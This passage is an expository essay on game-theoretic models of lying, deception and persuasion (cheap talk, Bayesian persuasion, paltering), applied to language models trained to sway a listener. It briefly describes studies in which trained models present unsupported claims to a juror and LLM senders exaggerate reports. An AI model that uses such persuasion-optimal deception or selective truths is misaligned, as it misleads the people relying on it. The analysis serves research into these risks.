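# When training on a listener's actions rewards lying over honest persuasion

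## Speakers, listeners and what counts as a lie

In game theory, a sender-receiver game models communication between two parties, only one of whom knows some relevant fact. The informed party, the sender, gives a message to the receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. Economists use such games to study sellers and buyers, lobbyists and politicians, and job candidates and employers. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the founding account of the case in which the message itself doesn't affect either party's payoff and the two parties want somewhat different things. That conflict of interest gives the sender a reason to exaggerate, leave things out or make things up.

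The same structure appears in machine learning when developers reward a language model for its effect on a listener. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, for example, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play a prosecutor before a juror. Game theory can show fairly exactly whether a sender in that position gains more from false statements than from well-chosen true ones, but only once "lie" and "deceive" have separate meanings.

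### The model and the courtroom

In the model, a sender knows the state of the world, θ, and a receiver does not. The receiver starts with a prior, a probability P(θ) for each possible state. The sender picks a message m, and the receiver hears it and picks an action y. Each then gets a payoff that depends on the state and the action. In the version in *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019), the sender's payoff may also depend directly on the message, which allows for fines or a bad conscience. The message affects the receiver's payoff only through the action the receiver picks.

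*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard illustration. A prosecutor and a judge agree that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge can convict or acquit, and gets 1 for a just decision and 0 for an unjust one. If the judge puts the probability of guilt at q, convicting yields q on average and acquitting yields 1 − q, so the judge convicts when q is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two choices are equally good, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

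If the prosecutor conveys nothing, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3, so the judge always acquits and the prosecutor earns 0. If the prosecutor always tells the whole truth, the judge convicts every guilty defendant and no one else, and the prosecutor earns an average of 0.30 per case.

Between those two policies lie many others, and the judge's reaction to each depends on Bayes' rule. Suppose the prosecutor calls every guilty defendant guilty, and also calls one innocent defendant in ten guilty, and suppose the judge knows this. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and all 30 draw the accusation. Of the 70 innocent, 7 draw it too. The judge therefore hears "guilty" 37 times, and it is correct 30 times, so the judge's posterior, the probability after the message, is 30/37, or about 0.81. In general, if σ(m | θ) is the rate at which the sender uses message m in state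 θ, the posterior is

μ(θ | m) = σ(m | θ) P(θ) / Σ σ(m | θ′) P(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the states θ′. The numerator counts the cases in which the state is θ and the sender says m; the denominator counts all the cases in which the sender says m. A receiver who reasons this way, from knowledge of the sender's actual habits, is a Bayesian receiver.

### Lies, true messages and whole truths

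A message can be called false only if it has a meaning that doesn't depend on how anyone uses it. Sobel assumes a common language in which every set of states has a message whose accepted meaning is "the state is in this set". Nobody has to use the message that way or believe it. A message is a lie if the true state is outside the set, and true if the state is inside it. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state.

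Sobel's credulous receiver takes every message at its accepted meaning. When told that the state is in some set, the receiver rules out everything outside the set and keeps the prior proportions within it. This is correct reasoning about the literal content, but it ignores why the sender chose the message. As a test case, suppose the sender sees a fair die land on 2 and the receiver is credulous.

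| Message | Status | Receiver's probability for a 2 | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a 2" | whole truth | 1 | no |
| "It is an even number" | true, not the whole truth | 1/3 | yes |
| "It is somewhere from 1 to 6" | true, not the whole truth | 1/6 | yes |
| "It is a 5" | lie | 0 | yes |

The second column uses Sobel's definition of lying, which departs from a long philosophical tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains that philosophers have most often defined lying as stating what one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the person believe it. Sobel's definition doesn't require that intention, so it typically counts an ironic remark as a lie, which the traditional definition usually doesn't. It also typically counts a boast that the speaker expects nobody to believe. Under both definitions,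 a statement can be a lie even if it fails to convince the listener.

Some evidence suggests that people tend to use the word "lie" in the same way. Sobel cites work by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight short stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three features affected whether readers called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. The main advantage of the leaner definition here is that one can check a message against the state without first working out what the sender was trying to do, which is hard with people and harder with a trained model.

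### Deception and damage

Deception, unlike lying, depends on the receiver. On Sobel's definition a message is deceptive in a given state if the sender had another message available that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. "Closer" has an exact sense here. The message m is deceptive if there is another message n, one that gives the true state some probability, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

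where p is less than 1 and ρ is some set of beliefs that gives the true state no chance at all. In words, m produces the beliefs that n would have produced, diluted with error. When the sender who saw a 2 says "an even number", the receiver's beliefs are one third certainty of a 2 and two thirds an even split between 4 and 6. The dilution is plain, and the message is deceptive. With only two states the test is simpler still: a message deceives if another message would have put a higher probability on the truth.

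Whether a message is deceptive depends on how it compares with the other messages the sender could have sent, not with what the receiver believed at the start. If a die lands on 2, saying "an even number" doubles the receiver's probability for a 2, from 1/6 to 1/3, but it still counts as deceptive because the sender could have said "a 2". Sobel considers measuring against the receiver's prior instead and rejects it, partly because it would sometimes count a sender as deceiving a receiver who had paid no attention. Under Sobel's definition, a receiver whose beliefs never change cannot be deceived, and a sender with finitely many messages always has some way to avoid deceiving.

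It follows that even a perfectly rational receiver can be deceived. In the example of the prosecutor who accuses one innocent defendant in ten, the judge gives a falsely accused defendant a 0.19 probability of being innocent, whereas the message "innocent" would have raised it to 1. The judge's beliefs are right on average, and the judge knows that some accusations are false but cannot tell which. Other writers use "deception" more narrowly. Sobel mentions economists who reserve it for cases where the receiver's beliefs do not match the sender's actual strategy, and Wei and colleagues reserve it for a model that recognises a claim as unsupported and presents it anyway.

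A message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a decision with a higher payoff in the actual state. The false accusation just described is damaging because the judge, at a posterior of 0.81, convicts an innocent person and earns 0, where the truth would have earned 1. If the prosecutor instead accuses half of the innocent defendants, the judge hears "guilty" in 65 of 100 cases, and the defendant is guilty in only 30 of those 65. The posterior is then 0.46, so the judge acquits. Each false accusation is still a lie, and still deceptive because it leaves the judge far less sure of innocence than the truth would have, but it does no damage and earns the prosecutor nothing.

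Ordinary people, not only theorists, seem to care about the difference between the first two of these ideas. In *Deception Aversion*, Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo used a laboratory game designed to detect a reluctance to create inaccurate beliefs, and found strong support for such a reluctance, distinct from the well-documented reluctance to misreport.

### Lies that fool nobody, and truths that mislead

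Suppose every referee grades job candidates from 1 to 5 and habitually adds a point, so a candidate who deserves a 2 gets a 3. The 3 is a lie because its accepted meaning excludes the true grade. But every employer knows the habit, subtracts the point and arrives at the right belief, so the lie does not deceive. Sobel gives inflated recommendation letters and sales claims as examples, and notes that such talk is commonly called puffery.

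Once employers expect referees to inflate scores by a point, an honest score misleads them. If a referee writes "2" for a candidate worth 2, the employer subtracts a point and concludes 1, whereas a "3" would have led to the right answer. In the model in Kartik's (2008) *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, senders nearly always exaggerate even though it is costly, because a receiver who expects exaggeration would underrate an honest sender. Kartik's real-world example is a stock analyst whose firm has an underwriting relationship with the company under review. The model also shows that exaggeration stops being harmless near the top of the scale. Candidates worth 4 and 5 both get a 5, so the employer can no longer undo the exaggeration.

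Puffery is innocent only if the audience really does discount it. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983), the American regulator of advertising practices, said it would generally not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. It also recalled a case in which a seller had advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The FTC rejected that defence because the phrase, among other gross exaggerations, would make buyers more inclined to think the antenna superior. The legal scholar Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, objects that courts assume without evidence that consumers do not rely on such claims. That seems the right assumption to question. The words of an advertisement are enough to show whether it is a lie, but not whether it deceives, because the same sentence can leave sceptical readers well informed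 and deceive credulous ones.

The opposite case is a true statement that misleads. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2014) study paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. In one of their examples, a firm's sales have grown for ten years, but it expects no growth next year. Its negotiator mentions the ten years of growth and leaves out the forecast. In another, a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems. The car has failed to start twice in the past year and needed a mechanic both times. The seller truthfully replies that it drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week at five degrees below zero Fahrenheit. Rogers and colleagues distinguish paltering, where the speaker helps create the mistaken belief, from mere omission, where the speaker stays quiet and lets an existing one stand.

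Taken literally, the used-car reply fits a car with a history of trouble about as well as one without, so a credulous receiver in Sobel's strict sense would learn very little from it and keep roughly the prior. The reply misleads buyers who read more into it than its accepted meaning because they naturally assume that a seller with something to admit would have admitted it when asked. A Bayesian buyer who knows how sellers talk would notice that the seller hadn't answered the question. Palters therefore work on receivers who trust the speaker to be forthcoming, whereas plain lies work on those who trust the words.

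Much selective truth is therefore deceptive in Sobel's sense. Selective truth differs from lying only in that the accepted meaning of the message includes the true state, and that difference does not separate good conduct from bad.

### The question, stated exactly

Three models differ in what they let the sender do. In cheap talk, messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, nobody can check them, and they don't bind anyone. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a rule for its messages before learning the state, and the receiver knows the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does this by choosing an investigation and reporting its outcome in full. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can share only the truth, though not necessarily all of it, and makes no commitment about what to share.

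Let V(any) be the sender's highest expected payoff when every message is allowed, and V(true) its highest expected payoff when only true messages are. The prior, the payoffs, the sender's power to commit and the way the receiver interprets messages are the same in both cases. Lying benefits the sender if V(any) is greater than V(true), and the difference is how much the sender gains from being allowed to lie.

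Comparing a liar with a sender who tells everything can overstate the gain from lying. The prosecutor's 0.30 is the payoff from telling the whole truth, but V(true) also covers vagueness and silence. Where those do better than full disclosure, the sender can get some of that apparent gain without making a false statement. Being able to lie can also hurt the sender. The word "guilty" settles the matter if false messages are impossible, but if they are possible, a Bayesian judge gives it less weight, even when it is true. V(any) can then fall below V(true).

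The prosecutor earns 0.30 by telling the whole truth and would earn 1 if the judge convicted everybody, so no policy, truthful or not, can add more than 0.70.

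## When words are free and bind nobody

With cheap talk, the prosecutor gets none of that 0.70 and also loses the 0.30. Cheap talk is sometimes more useful than this. How much a receiver can learn from it depends on what the sender wants, especially on whether the sender wants different actions in different states.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes two opposite mistakes economists make about cheap talk. Some ask why anybody would tell the truth when lying carries no penalty. Others assume that people who can talk will reach an efficient outcome. The first group overlooks that the receiver's response affects payoffs, so a receiver's mistake may hurt the sender too.

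Theorists study what talk can achieve by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where each side does its best given the other's and the receiver's beliefs fit what the sender actually does. The receiver in an equilibrium therefore always updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### What the sender wants

In Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows her own ability, and a company called Rayco must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. Rayco profits from putting able people in the demanding job and less able people in the undemanding one. At the start, it thinks Sally is equally likely to be able or less able.

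Suppose an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a less able Sally would find the demanding one too stressful. She then has no reason to mislead Rayco, because if Rayco misjudged her ability, it would put her in the wrong job. She describes her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her.

Now suppose the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability. A less able Sally will claim high ability as readily as an able one, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. It has to rely on its initial odds, and with Farrell and Rabin's numbers it does best by giving everyone the undemanding job. A less able Sally gets 1 from that job, the same as if she had been honest, so she gains nothing from being free to lie. An able Sally gets 0 instead of the 2 she would have got if Rayco could have trusted her.

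A sender with a constant bias falls between these extremes. Sally's ability now lies on a continuous scale, and the higher Rayco rates her, the more pay and the harder work it offers. She would like Rayco to overrate her by some fixed amount b, but no more, since she does not want to end up in a job she cannot do.

Even when interests coincide, honest talk is not the only equilibrium. If Rayco ignores everything Sally says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, Rayco is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when the two sides share a language and have no conflict of interest. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right for Sally's first situation, but in her second, asking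 why she wants to be believed leads back to the babbling equilibrium.

### A constant bias

In the usual version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver picks a number y. The receiver loses (y − θ)² and the sender loses (y − θ − b)², so the receiver wants y to equal θ and the sender wants it to equal θ + b. In this example, b = 0.1.

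Exact reports cannot last. If the receiver takes them at face value, the sender adds 0.1 to each. A receiver who sees this subtracts 0.1, so the sender adds 0.2, and so on without end. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument assumes every message has a precise meaning. If the receiver only distinguishes a few broad ranges, claiming the next range up may exaggerate more than the sender wants, so talk can still convey some information.

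So suppose the sender says only which of N intervals contains the state, and let the boundaries be 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the interval, which minimises the expected squared error. At a boundary t_j the sender must be indifferent between the interval below and the interval above, because otherwise a sender just to one side of the boundary would prefer to claim the other side. Indifference means that the sender's ideal action, t_j + b, lies exactly halfway between the two midpoints:

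t_j + b = ½ [ (t_{j−1} + t_j)/2 + (t_j + t_{j+1})/2 ].

Rearranging gives

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, so high reports are vaguer than low ones. This is what keeps the sender from exaggerating: a claim to be in the next interval up brings a large jump in the receiver's action. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, the N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1). They have to add up to 1, and ℓ has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

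2bN(N − 1) < 1.

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the sender can use at most two. The lowest interval then has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The sender reports whether the state is below or above 0.3, and the receiver picks 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants the receiver to pick 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both options.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum number of intervals for other biases: seven when b is 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. From b = 0.25 upwards, babbling is the only equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (2021),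 and the theorem still holds.

The vagueness adds to both players' losses. Within an interval of length ℓ, the receiver's squared error averages ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The receiver's expected loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals, here (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. Because a Bayesian receiver is right on average, the sender's expected loss is the receiver's loss plus b² = 0.01, or about 0.041.

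| With b = 0.1 | Sender's expected loss | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.093 | 0.083 |
| Two intervals, the best equilibrium | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| Whole truth, and the receiver believes it | 0.010 | 0 |
| State plus 0.1, and the receiver is credulous | 0.0003 | 0.009 |

Before learning the state, then, the sender would like the receiver to know as much as possible. A sender who could not lie and told the whole truth would lose only 0.01, the least that a sender with this bias can lose against a Bayesian receiver. The freedom to lie adds about 0.031 to each side's loss. Sobel notes that in games of this kind both parties would do better with full honesty than in any equilibrium. But the sender's preference changes on learning the state. A sender who sees 0.5 and has the receiver's trust would rather the receiver believed 0.6.

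If the receiver is credulous, the sender can report the state plus 0.1 and get exactly the action it wants, except when the state is above 0.9 and the scale leaves too little room to exaggerate. But the sender hardly needs to lie. If the state is 0.5, the statement "it is between 0.5 and 0.7" is true, and a receiver who takes it literally picks 0.6, as the sender wanted. A similar statement works for every state up to 0.8. With a fine scale and a rich language, the sender can use selective true statements to achieve nearly everything it could with false numbers.

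Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the sender's role and told them the state, the bias and the payoffs. The models mostly reported the state plus the bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum, and it made almost no difference whether the prompt asked for honesty or for the highest payoff. The receiver was a statistical decoder fitted to the messages, so it learned to subtract the bias. The researchers conclude that the exaggeration gave the models no advantage.

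That is true in comparison with plain honesty, but the models did far better than strategic senders would have. At b = 0.12 their median loss was about 0.016, while their loss in the best equilibrium would have been about 0.050. A determined sender would have exploited the decoder's correction by adding 0.24 instead of 0.12. The models did not, which kept the decoder well informed. Some of them could also use the interval strategy. When the prompt gave the number of intervals, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages.

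The limit on N applies only to equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it as one that no architecture can exceed. But in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) simulated a reinforcement learner that never settled into an equilibrium and conveyed more than the best equilibrium allows.

### Free talk in the courtroom

Like the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless, the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. If the judge starts out trusting the prosecutor, the prosecutor does best to call all 100 defendants guilty. But only 30 of them are, so a Bayesian judge who expects this keeps the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquits.

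A more restrained prosecutor, who accused only one innocent defendant in ten, would do better if the restraint were credible. But if the judge convicts on the word "guilty", the prosecutor earns 1 by saying it about an innocent defendant and 0 by not saying it, so the prosecutor will say it about all 70 innocent defendants.

The prosecutor cannot get round this by choosing words more cleverly. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) give the general condition that, in each state, the sender sends only the messages that are best for the sender in that state. The prosecutor ranks messages the same way whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so every message in use must bring the same chance of conviction. The judge's posteriors, weighted by how often each message is sent, must average to the prior of 0.3, so at least one message leaves the judge at 0.3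 or lower, and the judge then acquits for certain. Since all the messages bring the same chance of conviction, that chance is zero.

The messages may still carry some information, as when the prosecutor accuses all the guilty defendants and half of the innocent ones. The judge acquits anyway, and the prosecutor has no reason to change strategy because no other message would lead to a conviction either.

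When talk is free, V(any) is 0, while V(true) is at least the 0.30 the prosecutor would get by telling the whole truth, so being able to lie leaves the prosecutor worse off by at least 0.30. The judge is also worse off, deciding 70 cases in 100 correctly instead of all of them. Guilty defendants benefit, and innocent ones go free either way.

A credulous judge, by contrast, would convict all 100 defendants on the prosecutor's word, giving the prosecutor the full 1. The prosecutor has to lie to get this, because there are only two states and the only vague truth, "guilty or innocent", leaves a credulous judge's belief in guilt at 0.3. A prosecutor who faces a Bayesian judge but can commit to a rule in advance gets 0.60.

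### The same equilibrium in true words or false ones

The losses so far do not depend on whether the sender says anything false. In the equilibrium with two intervals, the sender can say "it is between 0 and 0.3" or "it is between 0.3 and 1", whichever is true, without revealing the exact state. Suppose the sender instead uses the first sentence for high states and the second for low ones. Every message is now a lie, except at the boundary. A receiver who knows about the swap draws the same conclusions and picks the same actions as before, so both sides earn the same payoffs.

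Sobel proves more generally that one can permute the messages in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, adjust the receiver's interpretation to match, and get another equilibrium with the same actions in the same states. So any equilibrium in which talk affects the receiver's action has a version that contains lies. Every equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model also has a version in which the sender always tells the truth. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally could say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, as long as Rayco understands the code.

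The prosecutor can likewise call every defendant guilty, which is a lie in 70 of 100 cases, or say "guilty or innocent" every time, which is never a lie. A Bayesian judge acquits everyone either way. The 0.30 disappears because the prosecutor could lie, so even a prosecutor who never did would lose it.

This makes the number of false statements a poor guide to how badly a Bayesian receiver has fared. A message can also be damaging without being deceptive in Sobel's sense. Suppose the state is 0.35, and the sender truthfully says "it is between 0.3 and 1". If the receiver only ever hears one of the two sentences, this message isn't deceptive, because the other sentence would have ruled out the true state. But it is damaging, because it leads the receiver to pick 0.65, which is 0.30 too high, whereas the other sentence would have led to 0.15, which is only 0.20 too low. The same goes for every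 state between 0.3 and 0.4.

Wording may not be quite as arbitrary as this. Players who share a language can start from its ordinary meanings, and it would be strange if they ended up completely reversing "high" and "low". Sobel describes an attempt by Kartik and Sobel to account for this. They required higher messages to go with higher states, then repeatedly removed strategies that players had no good reason to use. Only one equilibrium survived, and it used only the highest messages available. If those messages keep their ordinary meanings, the senders systematically exaggerate but fool nobody. Such arguments can predict how often senders will lie, but the receiver still learns only which interval the state is in.

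### Known motives and more than one option

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that a sender who wants the same thing in every state, as the prosecutor does, can gain from cheap talk when the receiver has more than two options. A think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other bad, with even odds, and only the think tank knows which. The lawmaker passes a reform if the probability that it is good is above 3/4, and is indifferent at exactly 3/4. Whichever reform is good, the think tank gets 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 from the status quo.

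With no information, the lawmaker keeps the status quo and the think tank gets 0. If the think tank named the good reform and the lawmaker believed it, the think tank would average 1.5. That isn't an equilibrium, because the think tank would then name reform 2 every time. It can make itself credible by making its favourite message less informative. Suppose it recommends reform 2 whenever reform 2 is good, and one time in three when reform 1 is good. Out of 120 cases, it recommends reform 2 in 80 and is right in 60 of them, so the lawmaker believes the recommendation is right with probability exactly 3/4. At that probability the lawmaker is indifferent between passing reform 2 and doing nothing, and does each half the time. Recommending reform 2 is then worth 1 to the think tank on average. Recommending reform 1, which the lawmaker always passes when recommended, is also worth 1, so the think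 tank has no reason to prefer one message to the other.

A graph can show the general result. The horizontal axis is the lawmaker's probability that reform 2 is the good one, and the vertical axis is the think tank's best payoff at that belief. The payoff is 1 from 0 to 1/4, where the lawmaker passes reform 1, then drops to 0 in the middle and jumps to 2 at 3/4. Cheap talk lets the think tank raise its payoff in the middle to the lower of the payoffs on either side, which is 1, but no higher.

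| Prior probability that reform 2 is good | No information | Cheap talk | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The filled-in graph is the quasiconcave envelope, the lowest graph that has no valleys and never falls below the original. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that its height at the prior is the most a sender with fixed motives can earn from cheap talk. The filling has to be level because every message the sender uses must be worth the same to them. A sender who can commit doesn't face that requirement and can also use sloping lines, so the last column is higher in the first two rows.

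The prosecutor's graph is a single step, at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. It has no valley to fill, so talk adds nothing. The think tank does gain from talk, but it gets only 1, less than the 1.5 it would average if it could not lie. Its lies can also be reworded truthfully, as before, but because it sometimes mixes the two states at random, a truthful version needs a sentence such as "there is a three in four chance that reform 2 is good".

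A speaker whose motives are known sometimes has no reason to lie. Lipnowski and Ravid consider a seller with several products who cares only about making a sale. If the products look equally promising to the buyer beforehand, the seller does best by truthfully naming the most valuable one. Naming another product would not make a sale more likely, because the buyer would respond to it in the same way.

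Even a very biased sender can be credible when it has information about several issues. In an example from *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are and wants its audience to think both are as serious as possible. If it cares about them equally, it can credibly say which is worse, because talking up one means talking down the other. If it gains four times as much from the first scandal, it would always name the first, but the audience can allow for this by raising its estimate of the first scandal only slightly when the network plays that one up, and its estimate of the second by a lot when the network plays up the second. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some comparison of this kind is always credible, however lopsided the sender's interests, as long as the audience knows those interests and they do not depend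 on the facts. Habu (2023), in *Essays on Strategic Communication*, finds that a sender can gain credibility in a similar way when audience members want different things, because a politician who pleases one voter in public may put off another.

In the network's case, talk informs the audience but doesn't benefit the network, because every credible message leaves the weighted total of the two estimates unchanged. A sender does benefit when one very high estimate is worth more to it than several middling ones, as it is for a seller who needs only one product to look good. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that when the weights are fixed, as the network's are, a long enough series of comparisons can reveal almost everything except the weighted total. A prosecutor with one defendant and one charge has nothing to compare, and always has a reason to overstate the only thing the judge wants to know.

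## When the speaker is bound in advance

A prosecutor can do much better than the 0 convictions that cheap talk yields by making a promise the judge can rely on. If the judge could count on the restrained prosecutor to accuse only one innocent defendant in ten, that prosecutor would win 37 convictions in 100 cases, 7 more than by telling the whole truth. The judge's posterior after an accusation would be 0.81, well above the 0.5 needed to convict, so the prosecutor could accuse more innocent people and still win convictions.

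### The best rule

Suppose the prosecutor commits to calling a share a of the guilty defendants guilty, and a share x of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the accusation falls on 30a guilty people and 70x innocent people. The judge convicts on hearing it if

30a / (30a + 70x) ≥ 1/2, or equivalently 70x ≤ 30a.

The number of convictions is 30a + 70x. Raising a adds convictions and loosens the limit on x, so the prosecutor sets a = 1. The limit becomes 70x ≤ 30, so the best x is 3/7. The prosecutor accuses all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The posterior is exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts all 60 while knowing that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's payoff is 0.60.

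No other rule does better. Any message that leads to a conviction must cover at least as many guilty defendants as innocent ones, and only 30 defendants are guilty, so at most 30 innocent defendants can be convicted. The result hardly depends on whether the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, since a prosecutor who accused 29 innocent people instead of 30 would lose just one conviction.

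Kamenica and Gentzkow point out two features of this solution that carry over to many other problems. First, when the judge acquits, the judge is certain of innocence. If the prosecutor ever called a guilty defendant innocent, changing that message would gain a conviction and make accusations more believable. Second, when the judge convicts, the judge is indifferent between the two verdicts, because otherwise the prosecutor could accuse a few more innocent people and still get convictions. The judge therefore gains nothing from listening, and makes 70 correct decisions in 100 (30 guilty people convicted and 40 innocent ones acquitted), the same number as by acquitting everybody.

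Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor doesn't know who is guilty. The rule is an investigation, in which the prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The prosecutor's best investigation comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The arithmetic is the same for a prosecutor who knows the truth and follows a partly random rule for reporting it, which is the version relevant to lying.

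### The concave envelope

The general method is to choose the receiver's beliefs first and work out the messages afterwards. As in cheap talk, the posteriors must average to the prior, here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction. If the sender wants message m to occur with probability τ(m) and to leave the posterior μ(θ | m), and the average comes out right, then the rule

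σ(m | θ) = μ(θ | m) τ(m) / P(θ)

does the job. For an accusation against an innocent defendant this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which is 3/7 again.

The graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt is still a single step at 0.5. A rule with two messages picks two points on this graph, and its average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has height 0.6 at a prior of 0.3. The highest value that any such line reaches at each belief gives the concave envelope, the lowest concave graph that never falls below the original. Its height at the prior is the highest average payoff a committed sender can get. The think tank's 1.67 at even odds is found in the same way, using the line from a payoff of 1 at belief 0 to a payoff of 2 at belief 3/4.

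The sender's goals determine the shape of its payoff graph, and so how honest its best rule is. The sender gains nothing from giving information if the graph is concave, and does best to tell the whole truth if it is convex. The sender with a constant bias has a convex graph. It loses least when the receiver is fully informed, so it would commit to complete honesty if it could. The prosecutor's graph is a step, which is neither concave nor convex, and the best rule there is only partly honest. For any prior probability of guilt p below 0.5, telling the whole truth wins a conviction with probability p. The best rule raises that to 2p, and half of the people convicted are innocent.

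Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication gives a sender more than this against a Bayesian receiver. The prosecutor therefore cannot get more than 0.60, whatever powers the prosecutor has. When false messages are impossible, the prosecutor can get 0.30 by telling the whole truth, so freedom to lie can add at most 0.30 before a Bayesian judge.

### Thirty false accusations

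If "guilty" has its usual meaning, it is a lie when the defendant is innocent, so the best rule produces 30 lies in every 100 cases. But the judge knows the rule and calculates the posterior from the frequencies, so the result would still be 0.5 if the message were "refer for conviction", which is not a claim about what the defendant did. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can always replace its messages with recommendations like this one, which the receiver then follows.

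The prosecutor could get the same result using only true statements. Suppose the rule is to say "innocent" about the 40 defendants the judge will acquit, and "guilty or innocent" about the other 60. The second statement is empty, and after hearing it the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts. V(true) is therefore 0.60, the same as V(any), so a committed prosecutor gains nothing from being allowed to lie.

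As with cheap talk, a committed sender with a Bayesian receiver can always make its messages truthful by rewording them this way, stating the odds where necessary, without changing the payoffs.

The extra 0.30 comes from pooling. The prosecutor sends the same message about 30 innocent people as about 30 guilty ones, so the judge cannot tell them apart. Changing that message from "guilty" to "guilty or innocent" removes the lies but leaves the two groups pooled. The 30 messages about innocent people remain deceptive and damaging, because "innocent" would have told the judge the truth and led to an acquittal. The new wording would affect only a credulous judge, who would convict on "guilty" and acquit on "guilty or innocent".

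### When a promise adds nothing

Some senders could do just as well without binding themselves. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2024) find that, with finitely many states and actions, commitment gives the sender no advantage over cheap talk if and only if some non-random rule is best for a committed sender. A non-random rule assigns each state a single message. The result leaves aside preferences that depend on exact coincidences.

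One half of the proof starts by assuming that the best rule is non-random. Barring coincidences, the receiver strictly prefers the action it takes after each message, so the sender could occasionally send the wrong message without changing the response. If the sender wanted to do this in some state, a rule that included these occasional switches would be better than the best rule, which is impossible. So in every state the sender already prefers the message the rule assigns, and would send it without having promised anything.

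The best courtroom rule is random, so commitment has value there. If the prosecutor could commit only to non-random rules, the best would be to tell the whole truth, which is worth 0.30. Being believed therefore gains the prosecutor 0.30 over cheap talk, and treating identical innocent defendants differently gains another 0.30.

A sender can get the same effect as tossing a coin by letting messages depend on something irrelevant, which Kamenica and Lin illustrate with school grades. They call a grading scheme fair if students who are alike in everything that matters to the school or to employers get the same grade. Their result implies that a school that gains from committing in advance, for instance to a cap on average grades, would ideally grade unfairly. The University of Chicago's business school has such a cap, at B+.

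Kamenica and Lin also calculate how common it is for commitment to add nothing. As the number of states grows, the share of all possible pairs of sender and receiver preferences for which this is true approaches 1 in 4 if the receiver has two actions and 1 in 27 if there are three. In nearly all of those cases, the sender gets its favourite outcome just by asking for it. This can happen even when the two sides want different things. If 70 of 100 defendants were guilty, for example, the judge would convict everyone without any information, so the prosecutor would gain nothing from commitment.

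### A promise that holds only some of the time

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) assumes that the sender's announced rule binds only with probability χ. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and sends any message it likes. The receiver cannot tell whether the rule was binding. The model reduces to Bayesian persuasion at χ = 1 and cheap talk at χ = 0.

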